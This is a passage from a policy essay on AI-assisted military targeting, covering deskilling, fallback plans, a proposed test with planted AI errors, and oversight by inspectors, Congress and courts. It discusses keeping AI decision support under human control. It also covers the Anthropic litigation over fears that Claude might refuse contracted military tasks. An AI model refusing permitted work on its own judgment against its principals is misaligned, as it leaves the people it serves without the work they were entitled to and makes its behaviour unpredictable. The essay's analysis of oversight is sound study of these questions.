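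Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the effect in a newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
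|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment, neither group performed significantly differently once the software was gone than before it was introduced. However, the trial wasn't randomised, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. It also cannot rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise.

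*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. The concern has a longer history in aviation, where Hawley notes that pilots who rely too much on automatic flight controls can lose basic proficiency. No public study seems to have measured targeting staff's skills before and after they adopted AI. Their loss could be worse than the doctors' because Maven takes over whole steps of the work, while a doctor using the software still handles the camera. Doctors also get laboratory results for the growths they remove, but analysts may never learn whether a building was what they thought.

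A headquarters can also lose a skill through staff turnover, even if no one forgets it. Suppose a targeting cell of 20 people replaces a third of its staff each year, at random, and trains the newcomers only on the software. After three years, about six people who have worked without the software will remain, and after five years, two or three will.

### Fallback plans and old skills

American units commonly prepare for lost communications with a four-layer plan: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. Colonel Marsh's headquarters might use a satellite link to the targeting software, then a copy on a local server, then voice radio with a printed target list. If all fail, a standing order could end planned attacks at a fixed time. The layers help only if they fail separately, so a satellite phone is a poor alternate for a satellite link if the enemy is jamming both.

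A fallback link also doesn't carry all the information that the main one did. The battery that shot down the Tornado could talk to its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, but it could not see the full air picture. A local copy of a no-strike list may stay useful for days, while a list of moving trucks is out of date within minutes. Each copy should therefore show when it was last updated, and staff should know which decisions it is too old to support.

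Some forces have kept or revived manual skills. US Army gunnery manuals still explain how to calculate firing data with charts and tables. The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the stars) in the 2000s and later brought it back, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. A position found from the stars is typically accurate to a mile or two. That is accurate enough for crossing an ocean but not for passing through a narrow channel in fog, so a captain who relies on it has to sail more cautiously.

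A targeting staff that loses its AI would likewise have to attack fewer targets. Taken literally, the claim that 20 people with Maven do the work of 2,000 means the same 20 without it could handle about 1 percent of the targets, or ten a day instead of a thousand. The real drop would probably be smaller, since staff would still have better computers and imagery than staff had in 2003. But a commander who keeps the old pace will approve targets that nobody has had time to examine. If a target will still be there next week, as a warehouse would, the best fallback is usually to wait.

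Few of the published texts on training are binding. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 822* (2023), the British policy on defence training, uses "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "could" for good practice. If part of the policy cannot be followed, a named senior official has to take responsibility for the resulting risk.

| Measure | Status | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| British staff working with AI must be suitably qualified, according to *Principles into Practice* | Requirement in JSP 936 | Whether being qualified includes working without the AI |
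| Controllers check each aircraft's IFF after take-off, and the cockpit warns of every kind of IFF failure | Recommendations of a senior RAF commander, under way in 2004 | Whether targeting software has similar warnings |
| Patriot crews train with "unbriefed surprises" | Recommendation of the Defense Science Board | How many surprises, and what counts as a pass |
| Patriot crews train longer, on "tough cases" | Recommendation by Hawley, partly adopted | Time for crews to become expert |

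No published American or British rule seems to require a targeting staff to prove that it can work without AI, though classified exercise plans may. The RAF's two measures would work well in a headquarters. Staff could send a known test vehicle through the system every hour, and the screen could show a warning when any feed stops. In Colonel Marsh's valley, a test vehicle in the north would have revealed the frozen feed by 02:00.

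### A test with three conditions

A force could measure these skills by having its targeting teams work through the same files in three ways. They would use the AI normally, then work from the images and reports without it, then use a version with planted errors, as in the exercise test for approvers. The errors should include valid targets that the software omits and invalid ones that it recommends. Organisers would score teams on time taken, wrong approvals and missed targets.

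People remember files, so no team should see the same one twice. The organisers would need three sets of files of similar difficulty and would vary which set each team gets in each condition. They would also need to know the right answers, either from old cases that investigators have settled or from staged targets on a training range. They should not tell teams whether their AI contains planted errors.

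Suppose each set has 100 files, of which 60 are sound targets and 40 should be refused. For the planted version, the software recommends 15 of the bad targets with high confidence and omits 10 of the good ones. Two teams might produce these invented results:

| Condition | Team | Minutes per file | Wrong approvals out of 40 | Missed targets out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | A | 6 | 2 | 3 |
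| With AI | B | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Without AI | A | 24 | 6 | 15 |
| Without AI | B | 20 | 4 | 9 |
| Planted errors | A | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Planted errors | B | 11 | 5 | 4 |

An ordinary exercise would rank Team A first, because with working AI it was faster than Team B and just as accurate. The planted errors show that Team A was mostly repeating the software's answers. Team B slowed down when the recommendations stopped making sense, and caught most of the errors. The gap between 14 and 5 wrong approvals is hard to attribute to chance, but the gap between 6 and 4 could easily be chance, so a commander should not use the smaller gap to choose between the teams.

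The organisers should not combine the three scores into one number, because a team could then make up for approving an attack on a school by finding two more rocket trucks.

The results would also help a commander decide how much to attack during an outage. Working around the clock, Team A can process 240 files a day with AI but 60 without it, and it makes more mistakes without it. Its headquarters could cap the team at 60 files a day or fewer in the fallback plan. A commander who had read the scores and still demanded 240 would struggle to convince an inquiry that the mistakes were unforeseeable.

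Staff who see fifteen planted recommendations in one sitting may become unusually suspicious, so routine training should spread a few over many days. The files must also stay on a separate exercise network, because a false label on a real school could cause the kind of mistake the exercise is meant to prevent if it reached the live database.

### What is worth the training time?

Each team in this example would need 60 to 65 hours for all three sets, which is too much to repeat every month. Teams could instead work one day a month without AI. For a cell of 20 people, that comes to 240 working days a year, roughly one full-time employee's work. This is small compared with the number of staff Maven is supposed to have saved.

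Already overstretched units will find it harder to stay competent without the AI. An air defence officer interviewed in Defense.info's *Visiting the US Army's "Silent Service"* said that a well-trained crew takes four to six months to build, and that each battery needs at least three. General James Mingus, quoted in The War Zone's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, called Patriot the Army's "most stressed force element" and said that one battalion had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. A new training rule would do little for these crews unless the Army also gave them fewer deployments or more people.

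Some old skills are not worth practising. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that combat across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace now moves faster than people can follow unaided. For some tasks this has been true for decades. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that ballistic missile interception is too fast and complex for a person to control each step, and that a crew facing many missiles at once needs a high level of automation. Crews therefore need to practise recognising a false track, identifying the system's mode and stopping a launch, rather than intercepting missiles manually.

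A force can also stop teaching staff to copy coordinates from one system to another, as long as someone can still read a map and check a grid reference. It should keep the skills people need to judge the software's answers, such as reading an image, working out how old a source is and estimating who will be near a building at a given hour. Planning a large air campaign by hand falls between these two groups. Few officers need to know how to schedule a thousand flights without software, but a headquarters needs enough officers who can schedule the fifty most urgent ones.

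## Who outside the chain of command can check it?

When a hierarchy investigates itself, the people who control the findings often have careers that depend on them. Suppose a headquarters runs the exercise with planted errors, and its teams approve 14 of the 40 bad targets. The general who set the pace the teams trained for also decides who sees that result, whether the teams retrain, and whether operations slow down until they have.

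The conflict of interest is worse after a bad strike. An investigation that blames an analyst does the commander little harm, while one that blames the deadline or the staffing could end the commander's career. This can affect the result even if nobody lies, because the commander usually picks the investigator and sets the questions. An investigator told to find out who misread an image may never ask why that person had so little time. Even an outside investigator may not solve this, since lawmakers say Central Command has withheld the Minab report.

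Military investigators also have advantages. They have security clearances, understand the equipment and can question a crew within hours. Only a commander can retrain a unit the next day. An outside body is useful if it can get the same records without the commander's permission and publish what it finds.

| Body | What it can compel | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Records and testimony | Cannot order changes; the Secretary can block some sensitive work, and the President can remove the inspector general |
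| Congress | Records, testimony, spending limits, new law | Usually needs a majority; depends on the Pentagon for secret information |
| National courts | Records, testimony, binding orders, criminal sentences | Someone with the right to sue or prosecute must bring a case; American judges rarely review strikes |
| International Criminal Court | Prosecution of individuals | Needs jurisdiction, and states' help with evidence and arrests |
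| UN fact-finding missions | Nothing | Can publish findings, as the mission on Iran did |
| Journalists and campaigners | Nothing | Can publish, but have no right to secret records |

No single body has every power it needs. The inspector general can read a file but must leave budget cuts to Congress, which may never see that file.

### The inspector general's review

The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but outside the military chain of command, and reports to both the Secretary and Congress. In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) published a review of the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm. The August 2022 plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of September 2025. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four (an appendix to the review lists six and five), but it had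 not fully completed any of them by the deadline.

Some of the problems predated the cuts. Fourteen Pentagon organisations said they had difficulty hiring and training qualified people. The steering committee in charge did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, and some of the entries were still as vague as "combatant commands".

In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed to eliminate or sharply reduce the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which gives commands training and expert help. The Army also proposed scrapping the plan and the policy behind it. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work had stopped anyway. The steering committee had met seven times by December 2024 but not again by September 2025. The Army stopped paying for a shared data platform after three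 of its five test releases. The centre lost many of its staff and leaders, and an official at one combatant command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm personnel and functions by March 2025.

This makes accountability harder because there is no announced decision that an investigator could ask someone to explain. Officials stopped spending on a programme they expected to lose, and each could call that prudent.

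The platform would have given every command a standard way to report civilian harm and store the records. Without it, an outside auditor will find it harder to compare one command's strikes with another's. The plan also called for intelligence and operations staff to use standard words for degrees of certainty, which might have kept "probably rocket storage" from becoming "rocket store". The inspector general doubted that the Joint Staff's work on this met the plan's intent, and the Joint Staff disputed the criticism.

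Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a civilian-casualty policy, oversee compliance with it and operate the centre. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* describes this as a finding that the Pentagon is violating the law, a stronger claim than the review makes. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader that it was breaking the law, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

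The Pentagon's response shows how little an inspector general can force. The review recommended a plan for complying with the two statutes. The under secretary for policy saw no need for one, saying the Pentagon already complied because it had appointed the required official and the centre still had full-time staff. The recommendation was therefore still unresolved when the review came out. Officials had also refused to let the evaluators observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress. They said the tool's data was too poor to be useful, which may be true, but the evaluators could not check this without access.

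Staff may also do work that nobody uses. The Intercept (2026) quotes Wes Bryant, a former official at the centre, who says that its remaining staff have no view of operations and that most of their work is "being thrown into the wind".

The review did not examine AI, but it covers the people who might have noticed a playground at Minab. On 11 May the DoD Office of Inspector General announced its next evaluation, which is closer to the subject and will examine how Southern Command, the headquarters for Latin America, runs its targeting cycle.

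### What Congress has asked for

Congressional committees can subpoena records and witnesses, but normally only with the majority's support, so minority members mostly write letters. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that his cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties on civilian harm, The Intercept reports.

Senator Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, wrote on 12 June, a week after the President ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. In the letter, published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he asked six questions and requested answers within two weeks. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by the recommendations of AI decision-support systems, which the 2023 directive does not cover. He also asked which civilian-harm staff were working on the risks of these systems, and whether the Defense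 Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones in large numbers, had any such staff. He raised the possibility that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. These are good questions, but a letter from one senator has no legal force.

At a hearing on 19 May, Republican Senator Joni Ernst also questioned the directive, saying the Pentagon was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace that it "was not designed to contemplate". The group's budget request had risen from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. But he cited the enemy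 threat and the lessons of the war with Iran, and he expected the policy to change more often in future. Gallego feared that a quick revision would remove safeguards, so the wide agreement that the directive is out of date doesn't extend to what should replace it.

On 16 September, witnesses warned the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission can publicise a problem, but it cannot pass a bill and, unlike a House committee, cannot subpoena the Pentagon.

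Lawmakers could settle some of these questions in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft, finished on 10 June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the draft, that phrase would require that people be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system keep records of its target selection data and logic. The Pentagon would have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository. AI could not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it could still help choose nuclear targets.

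The record-keeping rule would help outsiders most. It would be a statute, which a Secretary cannot rewrite as if it were a directive, and a unit that kept no log would be breaking the law. The committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee is not trying to slow the Pentagon down. The draft assigns the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

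The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. It includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Both versions have some form of incident reporting, so that part is more likely to survive than the rest. In the Senate, a vote to open debate failed on 14 July. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explained that the bill's future was uncertain after the midterm elections. None of these provisions is law, and no agreed text seems to have appeared by early December.

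Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. They could then subpoena the Minab report instead of asking for it. They could also use funding as leverage. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate's version of the bill already restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, and Congress could make the release of an overdue investigation one of those objectives. Cutting the drone budget would be less targeted, since it would limit how many drones a force can buy but not how carefully anyone uses them.

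### Telling a legislature within 72 hours

Most of this oversight comes after something has gone wrong. Malik and colleagues propose requiring a government to tell its legislature whenever it authorises an autonomous cyber weapon. The requirement would cover offensive systems that can start an operation without a person approving each engagement and that could affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools would be exempt.

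Malik and colleagues would require the government to report to an oversight committee with a legal right to see secret material within 72 hours of the authorisation. The government would have to confirm that it had established who deployed the system and who commands it, and that someone had assessed proportionality. It would also have to identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, but would keep the underlying evidence. The committee could question the reviewers in closed session, because consistent answers are harder to fabricate than a form, and would then publish a redacted summary.

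The objection that reporting would slow operations is the easier one to answer. The reporting period starts when the commander authorises the system, so nobody has to wait for the committee. If a similar rule covered Colonel Marsh's drones, her patrol could fly on Monday night and the committee might hear of it on Thursday. The report would come too late to save anyone in the valley on Monday, but it could lead the committee to ask about the fog before the next patrol.

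The number of reports is a bigger problem. If a force flew 40 such patrols a day, the committee would receive about 1,200 reports a month. At two hours each, the reports would occupy 15 people full time. Instead, one report could cover a standing authorisation, with a new report whenever the area, the type of target or the limit on civilian harm changed.

Secrecy laws are a more serious obstacle. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that the laws that give these bodies access to classified information often prevent them from examining particular operations.

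| Country | Main obstacle to receiving the report |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The committee may consider an operation only if it and the Prime Minister agree that the operation is not part of an ongoing one |
| Australia | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| France | The law excludes ongoing operations and the government's instructions for them |
| Germany | The committee oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
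| India | The defence committee has no legal right to secret briefings |
| United States | The intelligence committees could receive it, but only for operations run under intelligence law |

The finding that only the American committees could clearly receive such a report rests on the researchers' own reading of the statutes. They had three copies of a language model code the same laws independently, and all three agreed. Copies of one model may share the same mistakes, so agreement from a second human reader would be better evidence.

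A compromise could follow Canadian law, which lets a minister stop the oversight committee from reviewing an ongoing operation if the review would do harm. The minister has to give reasons, and the restriction ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to hand over the authorisation record at the start. The committee would then hold the record even if it had to wait to examine it, so nobody could quietly rewrite it after a bad result.

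American law already requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, a category that covers lethal or capture operations against particular people. The same deadline applies to sensitive military cyber operations, and the committees also receive a quarterly briefing on all offensive cyber operations. Congress could extend the 48-hour rule without creating a new institution.

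If the duty applied only after an internal finding, a government could still avoid it by never making the finding. Malik and colleagues admit this and would attach the duty to the authorisation instead. Their design is untested, and they acknowledge research suggesting that legislators would rather wait for complaints than inspect regularly.

The proposal would also not cover Maven, because a person approves each target. For decision-support systems, a legislature would learn more from reports about standing choices, such as the error rate a force accepts before using a program. If the allegations about Lavender are right, someone accepted an error rate of 10 percent for a list of people to attack. A committee could examine that single decision without slowing any strike, because it was made in advance.

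### Can a supplier refuse?

The company that makes the software sometimes knows more about its faults than any legislator. In 2024 the Pentagon began using Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, in connection with military operations, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations broke down.

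On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, and the cases have had opposite results.

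| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Blocked the first designation for the time being |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Declined to suspend the second |
| 27 August | District court in California | Ruled the first unlawful |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the second by 2 votes to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence "slim". She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a company that criticised them, and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract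 allowed. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

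The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but this ruling does not stop other agencies from buying it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicts that the full court will agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

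Neither court had to decide whether a supplier should be able to limit how a military uses its product. The government has a good argument that suppliers should not have this power. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but a software company is not accountable to voters. A commander also needs to know before an operation what the equipment will do. If a planning tool blocks a lawful order during an air defence battle, the people being defended may die. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when the maker of essential software keeps control over lawful military uses.

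However, a weapon can be lawful in principle but too unreliable to use in a particular place. No American law or published policy bans autonomous weapons outright. The maker may also have seen a weapon fail in tests the buyer never ran. Patriot's testers knew that its software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training courses did not include this warning. A supplier that refuses to sell a product for a task the product can't perform safely may be protecting the military's own forces as well as civilians.

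Even if the designation was lawful, it could also discourage other suppliers from warning about what their models cannot do. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can promise to develop its products safely if the Pentagon can blacklist it over any safeguard it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

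A supplier is a poor substitute for public oversight. It may not know how a military uses its product, it wants to sell more, and a rival may accept the terms it refused. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented the Minab strike because, according to the available accounts, people approved the target.

NSPM-11, the President's memorandum of June 2026, includes terms against suppliers disabling AI systems that the government uses. Such a rule is reasonable for a system already in operation, because a company should not be able to shut off a headquarters' AI during a battle. But the rule should not prevent a company from refusing a contract or disclosing a fault. Unlike a hidden switch, a limit written into the contract and tested before delivery is something the commander can plan around.

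A better arrangement would let the supplier warn against a use but not veto it. The contract would require the supplier to report in writing any use for which its tests show the product to be unreliable, with copies to the inspector general and the defence committees. The Pentagon could overrule the warning, but a named official would have to sign the reasons. The supplier could decline to renew the contract, with enough notice for the force to find a replacement. If the weapon failed as the supplier had predicted, an investigator would know who had read the warning and chosen to go ahead.

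### International promises

Other governments have less power over an armed force than its own legislature does, and most of their agreements on military AI are voluntary. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Those states promise legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, training to reduce automation bias, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration has no inspectors or penalties, so a state that ignores it risks only damage to its reputation.

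The REAIM summits, a separate series on responsible military AI, have lost support. About 60 states endorsed the "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, which is also not binding. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons were the most likely route to binding rules, but they required consensus and ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate one through the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, or outside the UN, as states did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, but it could put pressure on others, especially allies who want to fight alongside its members.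 A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover software that recommends a school as a target and leaves the approval to a person.
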